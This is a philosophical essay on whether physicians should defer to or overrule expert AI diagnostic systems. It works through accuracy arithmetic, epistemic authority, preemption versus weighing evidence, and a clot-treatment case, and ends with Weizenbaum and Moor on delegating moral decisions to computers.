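Near the end of their chapter, Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that gets nine out of ten such cases right, while the human "tends to score a seven". These figures are enough to work out how often an override would help. Suppose that the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and that the errors are independent, so that a patient who misleads the machine is no more likely than any other to mislead the physician. Out of 100 patients, the results would on average be:

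| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

The machine and the physician disagree about 27 + 7 = 34 patients. One of them must be right each time, since there are only two possible answers, and the machine is right in 27 of the 34 cases, or about 79%. A disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt the machine, since it lowers the chance that the machine is right from 90% to 79%. But it lowers the physician's chance much further, from 70% to 21%.

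The physician doesn't have to insist on her own answer every time they disagree. Let *h* be the share of the 7 patients for whom she overrules the machine when it is wrong, and *f* the share of the 27 for whom she overrules it when it is right. Her interventions change the number of correct answers by

7*h* − 27*f*.

This is positive only if *h* is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as large as *f*. If she always overrules the machine, both shares are 1 and she loses 20 correct answers, which brings the total down to her own 70. If she catches half of the errors she could catch, she still loses correct answers overall when she overrules the machine in more than 13% of the disagreements in which it is right.

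The machine would still have the advantage if the errors were not independent, though the exact figures would change. If the two tended to make errors on the same patients, the machine would be right in an even larger share of their disagreements. Even if the physician were right about every patient the machine got wrong, the machine would be right in 30 of their 40 disagreements.

This helps show when Millar and Kerr are right about luck. If a physician is no more likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong than when it is right, her successes are luck, and she does harm overall. But suppose she overrules it in 60% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. She gains 4.2 correct answers and loses 2.7, so the total rises to 91.5. Her successes then reflect an ability to tell the machine's good verdicts from its bad ones, even if she can't explain how.

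Millar and Kerr would reply that she can't know she has this ability just because she feels sure, since experts on both sides of a disagreement tend to think that the evidence clearly supports them. This is a good reply to a physician who has only her confidence to go on, but a hospital could ask its physicians to write down when they would overrule the machine and compare their notes with what happened to the patients. If their recorded judgments beat the ratio of 3.9, the normative pull of evidence would favour letting those physicians intervene.

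The definition of an expert machine causes a further problem, because it compares the machine with the *average* human expert. The hospital needs to know how the machine compares with the physician it would replace, who may be much better than average. If she is right 95% of the time and the machine 90%, with independent errors, she will be right in about 68% of their disagreements. Millar and Kerr allow for something similar between humans when they say a senior physician's better record could settle a disagreement with a junior one.

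### What an average record hides

An average can also conceal cases that the machine handles badly. Suppose that a tenth of the patients take a drug that suppresses the immune system, and that the machine is right about only 50% of them, while physicians are still right about 70%. To reach 90% overall, the machine must be right about 94.4% of the other patients. If the hospital sends the patients on the drug to a physician and everyone else to the machine, its accuracy is

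0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 92%.

That is 20 more correct diagnoses per thousand patients than the machine would make alone. The machine still counts as an expert by Millar and Kerr's definition, and a hospital that relied on this definition might give it authority over every patient.

The example is consistent with the first step of the argument. If we ought to choose the option with the best expected results, we ought to choose the division of labour, because it does better than either party alone. But this division requires someone to recognise the difficult patients before anyone knows the answer. Here, a list of medications makes that easy. If the hospital instead picked a tenth of its patients at random and sent them to a physician, its accuracy would fall to 88%.

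Much therefore depends on what it takes to show that a machine is reliable. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people have good reason to believe a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to understand how it works. On this view, a physician can trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque program as long as the program is reliable.

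Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They can also test its robustness by checking whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. The other two kinds are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations and the judgement of experts in the field. Together, these are a better basis for trust than a single success rate. They also point out that reliability can vary between institutions, as it did when hospitals in New York and Copenhagen used Watson's cancer system.

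A system's accuracy can also change over time. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and the system correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis when their scans are unclear. Five years later the factory closes and the extra danger disappears, but the system may go on giving people from that area the more serious diagnosis. Some of them may then have surgery they don't need. The hospital may never notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised controlled trials, not Durán and Jongsma's kinds of evidence, could reveal the overtreatment.

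Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer in *Response to our reviewers* that their list was never meant to be complete, and that other indicators could be added, such as a measure of how uncertain each result is. They also say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether a system's output is reasonable and whether the data it received were sound. This concedes that a physician can have a good reason to doubt a diagnosis. If she knows that the factory has closed, overrules the diagnosis and turns out to be right, she hasn't just been lucky. She may have such a reason even under time pressure, since she may have known about the factory for years.

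Physicians may also know things about a patient that nobody has entered into the system. Bjerring and Busch, two philosophers who broadly favour relying on superior systems, cite a study by De Fauw and colleagues (2018) of a system that assesses eye scans. The system had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. But the gap narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient histories and notes they would normally have. A trial that withholds such information from the human experts may exaggerate how much a hospital would gain by replacing them.

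### From believing a verdict to acting on it

Even a perfectly relevant track record shows only that people should believe the machine, which is not enough to support Millar and Kerr's conclusion that the machine should decide.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that physicians have an obligation to believe what a better-performing machine concludes. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the reading of a specialist, who knows more and is more reliable. If a machine outperforms the specialist in the same ways, it is the expert relative to her, and the specialist should adopt its reading. Bjerring and Busch call this obligation *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it. They mention two things that might. Physicians may have practical know-how that nobody can encode in a machine,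 and patients may have a right to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning by AI.

This argument assumes more than Millar and Kerr's, because the machine has to outperform the best practitioners and have more information than they do. It also establishes less, because Bjerring and Busch treat the machine as an aid and allow a physician and patient to choose another treatment if the machine's recommendation conflicts with the patient's values. Similarly, a general practitioner who ought to believe a specialist's reading of a scan doesn't therefore have to give the specialist the final say over surgery.

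Durán and Jongsma make the same distinction more sharply. They think reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a machine's results. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. The two groups can disagree about what to do even if they both fully believe the algorithm.

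The disagreement can affect which decision-maker counts as better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 babies will develop sepsis. A machine misses 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so it classifies 950 babies correctly. A physician misses only 5 but raises 115 false alarms, so she classifies 880 correctly. The machine is more accurate, but it leaves more infected babies untreated. If one missed infection is as bad as *n* needless treatments, the machine does better only when 30*n* + 20 is less than 5*n* + 115, or when *n* is below 3.8. Most parents would probably set *n* far higher, which would give them good reason to prefer the physician.

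Millar and Kerr could reply that people should agree on how bad each kind of error is before they compare records. They suggest something similar for self-driving cars, where they would let experts set the safety margin in advance. The reply works well if the people affected want roughly the same thing. A patient with a blood infection almost certainly wants to survive with as little lasting harm as possible, so "desirable outcome" is clear enough in the emergency that Millar and Kerr emphasise.

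The case for handing over decisions is much less clear when patients want different things. One patient may accept a painful treatment for a small chance of living longer, and another may not. Véliz and colleagues point out that a system that recommends chemotherapy may rely on judgements about pain, longevity or bodily integrity that neither the patient nor the physician can discover. Durán and Jongsma propose that such a system rank the suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, instead of recommending one. This gives the patient a choice, but the ranking may reflect the same hidden judgements.

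Evidence-based medicine allows for these differences. In the definition Millar and Kerr quote, a clinician combines research evidence with her individual expertise. Bjerring and Busch quote a later definition, from Straus and colleagues (2019), which adds the patient's values. A physician who simply picks the option with the best average outcome therefore follows a narrower rule than the one evidence-based medicine recommends, so the authority of evidence-based medicine does not automatically support the first step of Millar and Kerr's argument.

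### Decisions without reasons

Bjerring and Busch's main concern is that a physician who meets the obligation to follow an opaque system may have to treat her patients worse in another way. They imagine a patient called Mary. A system trained on the records of millions of people puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. In a second version, the system predicts that removing both breasts is likely to succeed and that the hormonal treatment she would prefer is unlikely to. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each, but he can't tell her why her risk is so high or why her preferred treatment is unlikely to succeed, so Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make an informed decision.

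Millar and Kerr describe a related difficulty as a paradox. A hospital adopts a machine through evidence-based reasoning, but once humans can't understand how the machine works, nobody can give an evidence-based rationale for any particular decision it makes. The hospital can only cite the machine's past success. One of the two says they are deeply sympathetic to doctors who would trust human intuition and wisdom instead. But both agree that this is a weak reason to prefer the doctor if the machine is right nine times out of ten and the doctor seven.

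A common reply is that medicine has always used treatments without understanding how they work. Véliz and colleagues note that physicians used aspirin for many years before anyone understood its effects. Bjerring and Busch answer that a physician can at least tell patients about the trial of such a drug, including the age and sex of the participants and the size of the effect. With an opaque system, there may be no intelligible set of patient characteristics to describe.

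This answer confuses two kinds of information. A drug trial provides facts about the people who took the drug, and a trial of a diagnostic system can provide the same facts about the people it diagnosed. Mary's doctor lacks an account of how the system used her data, but a physician who prescribes a poorly understood drug also lacks an account of how it works in the patient. In *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes likewise argues that rigorous validation can provide much of the explainability that patients and physicians need to act autonomously. Véliz and colleagues identify a more important difference between drugs and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they receive new data, so a hospital may have to keep repeating its tests.

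Durán and Jongsma doubt that software that explains an opaque system would solve Mary's problem, because the explaining program may itself be opaque, and then users have no better reason to trust the explanation than the original verdict. The doubt is reasonable, but their own theory suggests an answer. If people can trust an opaque diagnosis because tests have shown the system to be reliable, they could also trust an opaque explainer that had passed suitable tests. Durán and Jongsma do accept that transparency can contribute to reliability.

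Reasons matter partly because they help people catch errors, and a hospital can measure that benefit. If physicians who see a machine's reasons get better at telling its good verdicts from its bad ones, their results will improve, and the normative pull of evidence will favour showing them the reasons. But Mary also wants reasons so that she can make the decision her own, which accuracy figures don't measure. Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, argues that using black-box algorithms would compromise proper patient care. Anyone who accepts this argument will need more than a better success rate to change their mind.

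Opacity is therefore a weak objection in the emergency, where the patient is too ill to deliberate and the physician has no time to study an explanation, but a much stronger one in Mary's case. It also undermines Millar and Kerr's distinction between urgent and unhurried disagreements. They expected extra time to help because people could examine the machine's rationale. If nobody can follow that rationale, extra time helps much less, although Mary's doctor can still use a week to order more tests or ask a colleague.

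### What the word "expert" adds

Millar and Kerr define an expert machine as one with better results and then argue that it should decide because it gets better results. They say openly that the evidence in the machine's favour is "stipulated by definition". The word "expert" therefore adds nothing to the argument. People can justify using a calculator for sums without calling it an expert, and replacing "an expert machine" with "a machine with a better record on these tasks" throughout the argument would make no step stronger or weaker.

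Someone might define "expert" more strictly, as Kim does by requiring experts to answer for their decisions. Calling a machine an expert would then add something to the case for delegation, but a good record would no longer be enough to make it one. The argument looks stronger than it is if people call a machine an expert because of its record alone, then argue for delegation as if it also met the stricter definition.

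Good results are easily mistaken for expertise, because in human experts the two usually go together. When a hospital hires a specialist in infectious diseases, it assumes that she can handle infections that never came up in her exams, and that she will notice when a patient's problem belongs to another field. Her training and her colleagues' experience of similar specialists support these assumptions. A machine's record supports them only if somebody has tested for these abilities. Calling the machine an expert in infectious diseases, instead of saying that it did well on a certain group of patients, encourages people to trust it with patients unlike those in the trial.

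Millar and Kerr mainly claim that the label "expert" describes machines like Watson more accurately than "tool" does. They also suggest that the features that distinguish these machines from tools might make people feel "more comfortable, even morally compelled" to delegate to them. That may be a good prediction, but feeling compelled to delegate is not a reason to do so. It is more tempting to call a system an expert if it talks like a specialist than if it prints a single number, but if two such systems have equally good records on the same patients, their results give equally good reason to delegate to either.

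The label "expert" could still be a useful summary of test results. A professional body might reserve it for systems that had done well on unfamiliar cases and on each major group of patients, and withdraw it if their results got worse. The physician in the emergency has no time to read the trials, so she would benefit from knowing that a machine had met this standard, though her justification for following it would still come from the tests.

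## Whether a machine's verdict should replace one's own judgement

Millar and Kerr want an expert machine's verdict to carry authority, but philosophers disagree about whether even a human expert's verdict should have that authority. Suppose the physician in the emergency accepts that the diagnostic system is more reliable than she is. She could set aside her own reasons for suspecting a different organism and believe the system, or she could keep those reasons and weigh them against its verdict.

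### Preemption and the track record

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the first option, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In that theory, an authority gives people *preemptive* reasons, which replace their other reasons instead of adding to them. Zagzebski's example is a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine, but if she accepts the law's authority, she stops without weighing either. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes the driver's other reasons as screened off, meaning that she still has them but they play no part in her decision.

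Zagzebski applies this to belief. A person may let someone else's belief replace her own thinking if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working the question out herself.

The main support for this view is Raz's track-record argument. Raz imagines that, on some range of questions, he is wrong more often than an authority. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer extra weight whenever the two answers differ. When the extra weight changes his mind, he errs only as often as the authority does, but when he sticks to his own answer, he errs as often as before. He would therefore do best to let the authority's answer replace his own every time.

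Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash. If green comes up 75% of the time, the rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green in about 75% of the trials, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The people do worse because they can't know when red is coming. Raz explicitly makes the same assumption, that no other relevant information is available. A physician who disagrees with a machine often has other information. The disagreement calculation for Millar and Kerr's example showed how good her interventions must be before they help. The track-record argument is conclusive only for people who can't meet that standard.

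### The expert as adviser

Lackey believes that people should never set aside their own reasons, however good the expert is. In her model, the expert is an adviser whose testimony is evidence that people weigh with everything else they know. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way, and there would be little point in having jurors if they didn't.

One of Lackey's objections concerns outrageous claims. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject the claim. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority. If a physician told her to take 4,000 pills an hour, she would trust the physician less than her own belief that this was too many. Lackey answers that a claim can only seem outrageous in light of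 other things a person knows, so the person must still be using those reasons.

Lackey also points out that the track-record argument doesn't require replacement. A person who always follows an authority because its word outweighs her other reasons gets the same results as someone who disregards those reasons. Lackey argues that she could do even better by following the authority except when she knows or is certain that it is wrong, or finds its claim highly doubtful.

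The first of these policies can't fail, because nobody can know that a true claim is false, but the other two can. A physician may feel certain and be mistaken, and if her certainty is a worse guide than the machine, she will do worse by acting on it than by following the machine. Lackey has shown that preemption isn't always the best policy, but not that these alternatives are always better.

A more worrying objection is that a layperson may be unable to weigh any evidence. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can only accept what the forensic scientist tells him. Lackey replies that he may still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and that the scientist's testimony may be such strong evidence that he is almost bound to believe it. This reply saves Lackey's theory, but it leaves almost no practical difference between advice and authority for such a person.

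The adviser model does capture something that matters to patients, an expert's ability to answer their questions. Lackey imagines Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer based only on the word of a competent colleague, who had no time to describe the test results. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know that the patient has cancer, but thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she can't answer his questions about it. A physician who passes on an opaque system's diagnosis without examining the patient's results is in much the same position, except that Matilda can ask her colleague later.

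In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks what remains of a duty to believe one's epistemic superiors if preemption fails, given that authorities can abuse their position. Lange gives the most detailed answer so far for machines.

### Artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald, a philosopher of expertise, helped extend this debate to machines with his 2025 article *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*. As Lange explains, some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Hauswald takes a functional approach, which requires an authority to be in a superior position, for example because it is better placed to provide reliable knowledge. A machine might meet this requirement without having any beliefs.

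Lange finds it very plausible that some machines already serve as authorities, and he treats this as a reason to reject definitions of authority that require beliefs. Bell places Hauswald among those who revise human-centred concepts to suit AI, and argues that such revisions do little to answer the important questions. This criticism is fair for questions about deference, because a physician still needs to know how much weight to give a diagnostic system even if a new definition lets it count as an authority.

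Lange considers a view he calls *AI preemptionism*. It holds that when a recognised artificial authority gives an output, the user should let it replace her own reasons for and against the proposition. The track-record argument for preemption seems especially strong for machines, since some outperform experts at narrow tasks and never get tired. But Lange thinks three standard objections to preemption also become stronger.

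Authorities make mistakes, and they may not have considered everything a layperson knows. Lange worries that a machine's impressive statistics will lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. He also worries that people can become stuck in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Hesitation or bad arguments sometimes reveal that a human authority is unreliable. Lange says machines lack such signs and may also shape what their users see. A physician who gives up her own reasoning for an opaque verdict has no new reasoning to replace it.

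The first two objections mostly concern how users are likely to behave. They are good reasons to train people or to design systems differently, but a user can rely on a machine because of its record without thinking it infallible. Lange also overstates the lack of warning signs. Watson's confidence levels were one, though they are useful only if lower confidence goes with more mistakes. The third objection is harder to answer, because better training won't give the physician reasons that the machine doesn't supply.

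Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the machine's output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. He turns this into a rule. The user defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
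3. A comparably reliable human or artificial authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

### The conditions applied to one patient

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a hypothetical case that fits this rule. A 75-year-old patient arrives with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. The standard treatment is anti-clotting drugs, but the patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, and clinical guidelines don't specify which treatment is best in such cases. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The hospital has used PE-TER for more than five years,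 and the system performs about as well as human clinicians.

The first condition is harder to apply than it looks. Dr Parker's question seems to fall within PE-TER's domain, since its developers designed it to recommend treatments for lung clots, including for patients at high risk of bleeding. But Pozzi and colleagues also suppose that it compared her patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. If few of those patients had bled before, the system's good record may not show how reliable it is for this one. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) similarly argues that a person's expertise covers a whole field, whereas their authority depends on how well founded their belief is on the particular question. Dr Parker therefore needs to know how PE-TER did with patients like hers.

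Nothing in the case suggests bias or recurring errors, so she has no reason under the second condition not to defer, though the hospital could use five years of records to check.

The third condition depends on who is deciding whether to defer. Dr Parker performs about as well as PE-TER, so she may be the comparably reliable authority who disagrees. The system also isn't clearly an authority for her, since it isn't superior to her. A newly qualified doctor would have more reason to defer to it, but under Lange's rule should reconsider if Dr Parker objected.

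The fourth condition is the most important here. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with these drugs and a fear of bleeding. PE-TER probably had none of this information. An earlier bleed on the same drug would be evidence that the full dose is dangerous. The fear alone is not evidence about the drug, though it may be a reason not to give it. Lange's rule is about what to believe, so it applies much better to an earlier bleed than to the fear.

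If Dr Parker does not defer to the system, she still has to decide what to think. Lange suggests that a user can give the new information to the system and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh her own reasons against its conclusion. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might settle on a short course of the drug, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

### Whether the exceptions make a difference

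A defender of preemption could accept most of Lange's rule. The first three conditions are grounds for doubting that a source is an authority on the question at hand, and Zagzebski already allows such doubts. When none of the conditions holds, Lange's user does what a preemptionist would do. Lackey thinks that allowing these doubts gives up preemption, because following an authority unless there is strong evidence against its standing is what people do when they weigh evidence.

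The fourth condition is a real but limited difference, since it covers only reasons the machine lacked. If a radiologist and a machine have the same scan and she reads it differently, she has no new evidence, and by default she should defer. A stricter total evidence view would let her count her own reading as well. Lange's rule is therefore close to preemption for the evidence human and machine share, and requires weighing only for the rest.

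A calculation shows when weighing other evidence against a machine's verdict changes the answer. Suppose that when a machine reports an infection in a certain group of patients, it is right nine times out of ten, so the odds of infection are 9 to 1. The physician then receives a laboratory result that the machine did not have. Among the patients the machine reports as infected, this result is three times as common in those who are not infected as in those who are. The odds fall to 9 to 3, a probability of 75%, so she should still believe the machine, but with less confidence. If the result were twelve times as common in the uninfected patients, the odds would be 9 to 12, a probability of about 43%, and she should think infection slightly less likely than not.

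Someone who screened off the laboratory result would stay at 90% in both cases. In the first case she would give the same answer as the physician, but she might skip a further test that a 25% chance of error would justify.

This also exposes a gap in Lange's rule, because any reason the system lacked triggers the fourth condition. A physician who stopped believing the machine's verdict in the first case would be wrong three times out of four. "Withhold or revisit" has to mean that she recalculates, at least roughly, rather than returning to her own opinion.

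Lange concludes that there is a case for human oversight based only on getting the right answer, not on responsibility or autonomy, because somebody has to notice when an exception applies. He also hopes that staying alert for exceptions will protect users from losing their skills. Software could detect some exceptions, for example by rejecting patients unlike those in the trials. But it can't use what a patient has said if nobody has entered it, so the fourth condition is the best argument against relinquishment in medicine. The argument is much weaker where the machine already receives all the relevant information, as in chess.

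Lange expects few current systems to meet his standard for an authority. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

### Whether deference needs someone to trust

Other philosophers doubt that a machine can have this standing. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the fact that scientists depend on work they can't check. A member of a large team may lack the training to judge a colleague's results, so she has to trust him. This trust is more than reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted him. Only someone who can answer for his actions can be trustworthy in this way.

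Scientists also use instruments they don't understand. Koskinen thinks this was acceptable because someone did understand the instruments and took responsibility for them, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. But many AI systems are *essentially opaque*, Humphreys's term for processes in which no human could follow everything relevant. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for how such a system works, so scientists can't rely on it by trusting someone who does. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of scientists' dependence on these systems, not that scientists should stop using AI.

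*Experts or Authorities?* proposes pairing the machine with a person, but this doesn't obviously repair the chain. Koskinen objects to similar proposals on the grounds that the person may be unable to tell when something has gone wrong. A scientist would notice if an image classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but she could easily miss a less absurd error.

The best reply is that scientists can trust the people who tested the system, as with AlphaFold2. A tester can be careless or dishonest, and scientists who relied on her report would rightly feel betrayed. Koskinen objects that a version of this idea by Durán and Formanek, early proponents of computational reliabilism, ignores trust and responsibility. Their account does leave these out, but both could be added. The chain of trust would then run through the testers instead of the designers.

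The same approach can partly meet Koskinen's concern about hidden value judgements. Even if nobody knows how a classifier came to favour false alarms over missed tumours, testers can count both and a hospital can decide whether the balance is acceptable. Her concern about unexpected failures is harder to meet. She describes a small printed image, devised by Brown and colleagues (2018), that makes classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. Before anyone had thought of such an attack, even an honest and careful tester could not have vouched that a classifier would withstand it.

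Human thinking is opaque too, but Koskinen argues that scientists judge a colleague's claim by a public justification that others can examine, not by what went on in the colleague's head. For an opaque system, the only such justification may be an approximate explanation produced after the fact. A record of tests is public, however, and may be enough for a physician who needs a diagnosis, though it is less satisfying for a scientist who wants to understand a disease.

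### Correlation and medical authority

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, object on grounds specific to medicine. They adopt Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice. In their account, medicine uses data to build theories about causes, whereas AI looks for statistical correlations without a theory. They conclude that AI is not an authority in medicine, even in a weak sense, and should be one of the tools doctors use. They accept that medicine may one day value knowing what is the case over knowing why, but they think this would be a major change and has not happened yet.

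The ethicist Alex London offers the best reply. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* reports his view that not every clinical decision rests on a full causal explanation, and that reliable performance under different conditions sometimes matters more. But the article agrees with Kerasidou and Kerasidou and warns against confusing reliable outputs with authority.

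London's reply works well for diagnosis. A rash can be good evidence of measles although it doesn't cause measles, and a pattern in a scan can be good evidence of a tumour even if nobody knows why the two go together. But a choice of treatment depends on what the treatment will cause. Suppose PE-TER learned from hospital records that patients on full doses did best. If doctors had avoided giving frail patients full doses, the patients who got full doses might have done better only because they were stronger. The correlation would then be a poor guide to dosing a patient with kidney disease.

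A randomised trial could settle that by comparing similar patients treated with and without the system's advice. It would produce causal evidence about the effect of using PE-TER, even if PE-TER contained no causal theory. So the objection is a good reason to demand such trials before deferring to a system about treatment, but it doesn't show that a system that passed them would lack authority.

### When clinician and machine disagree

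Grote and Berens applied the philosophy of peer disagreement to this problem. Philosophers have long debated whether people should become less confident when they learn that a peer, someone equally competent at the task, disagrees with them. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, they ask how much weight the clinician should give the algorithm's diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues report that Grote and Berens consider deferring reasonable, because developers have probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. That is a reason to prefer the algorithm's diagnosis to one clinician's, but it also means that the algorithm may repeat mistakes that most experts make.

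Two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, notes that doctors can't do this with an algorithm, because it can't adequately justify its reasoning. In the interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians treated an algorithm's second opinion on a possible melanoma as coming from a superior, and others as coming from a peer or someone less expert.

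One way to treat a dermatologist and an algorithm as peers is to combine their probabilities. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests adding them and rescaling the result. If the dermatologist puts the chance of melanoma at 70% and the algorithm's estimate is 20%, the combined figure is 45%. This gives both the same weight, which makes sense only if they are equally reliable. But different probabilities can justify the same action, since either 45% or 70% would be ample reason to take a skin sample.

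Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which a second physician must give an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. They argue that two physicians can share reasons and responsibility in a way that a physician and a machine can't.

Whether this improves the diagnosis depends on the second physician. In the earlier example, the machine was right in 27 of its 34 disagreements with the physician. A second physician who was also right 70% of the time, and whose errors were independent of the machine's and the first physician's, would be right in only about 24. If her opinion decided the diagnosis, patients would do slightly worse than if the hospital had followed the machine. The rule would help only if discussing the case with her colleague raised her accuracy above 79%.

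Pozzi and colleagues also object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a dangerous clot may not have, and that the second physician may recommend yet another treatment. They add that the rule leaves cases unchecked when human and machine agree, although both may be wrong. This last objection is only partly justified. In the same example, both were wrong in 3 of the 66 cases in which they agreed, so a hospital with few specialists would do well to have them review the disagreements. But agreement would be much less reassuring if the machine had learned the physicians' mistakes.

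Many guidelines require that a human be able to overrule the machine, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Most patients seem to want this too. In a 2021 survey, *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 153 of 229 patients said that the physician's diagnosis should prevail in a disagreement, and 6 chose the AI's. But as Pozzi and colleagues point out, giving physicians the power to overrule a machine leaves open when they should use it. They mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overrode a computerised safety system.

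Pozzi and colleagues would ask what a disagreement is about before trying to resolve it. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, give the same evidence different weight, or reflect different views about which risks are worth taking. A further test may help if the evidence differs, but it can't settle whether a patient should fear a clot more than a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues also want to abandon talk of epistemic authority, because they take an authority's word to be a reason for disregarding other evidence. That objection applies to preemption, but not to Lange's view, on which the machine's output is to be combined with other evidence.

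They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. This is plausible for Dr Parker, who can monitor her patient and change her mind. It helps the physician in the emergency much less, because she can't investigate the source of the disagreement in a few minutes. Her hospital could do some of that work beforehand by listing the kinds of patients for whom its system performs poorly and the facts the system never receives. If her patient isn't on the first list and her doubts don't rest on anything on the second, she should usually follow the machine.

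## Whether moral decisions can be delegated to an expert machine

The physician and her patient with the blood infection want the same result, so a record of past results helps them decide whom to believe. But when a judge sentences a burglar, people disagree about what the sentence is for, and nobody can check afterwards whether three years was correct. Supporters of giving such a decision to a machine need to say what it would mean for the machine to make it well.

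### Weizenbaum's prohibition and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, held in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that some decisions should never be left to a computer, however well it performed. Bruce Buchanan, a member of the Stanford group then working on MYCIN, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even readers who did not share Weizenbaum's alarm could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

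According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of computation that someone could eventually program. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other things that no calculation includes. His main examples are judges and psychiatrists. In a passage quoted in Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he calls it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. He grants that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

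Weizenbaum's claim is too strong. Suppose a legislature sets the sentence for every offence in a table, according to the number of previous convictions, and a program applies the table. The legislature has already accepted the basis for the program's decisions. A fixed table may be a bad way to sentence people, but it is just as bad when a judge applies it. Weizenbaum's claim is more plausible for decisions that most systems leave to the judge, such as how much weight to give a burglar's remorse, or the fact that his children will lose their home if he goes to prison.

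Weizenbaum thought computers would get moral decisions wrong because they are outsiders to human life. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may treat the members of a tribe better than any of them could, and a computer may be very good at decisions about infections although it will never have one. The reply is less convincing for punishment, because a good sentence depends on how much suffering five years in prison involves, and perhaps only a creature that can suffer really knows that. However, most judges have never been to prison, which may weaken this objection.

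Moor thought that a computer's competence is an empirical matter, and that the right evidence depends on the decision. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of picking winners shows competence even if the bettor can't explain his picks. Grading essays has fuzzier standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so a colleague has to evaluate the professor's reasons. Moor put MYCIN partly in this group because experts disagreed about some treatments, although they accepted its recommendations in 75% of the cases in an early evaluation. He also included sentencing, where he thought a computer could in principle demonstrate competence by the quality of its justifications, which might range from detailed precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice".

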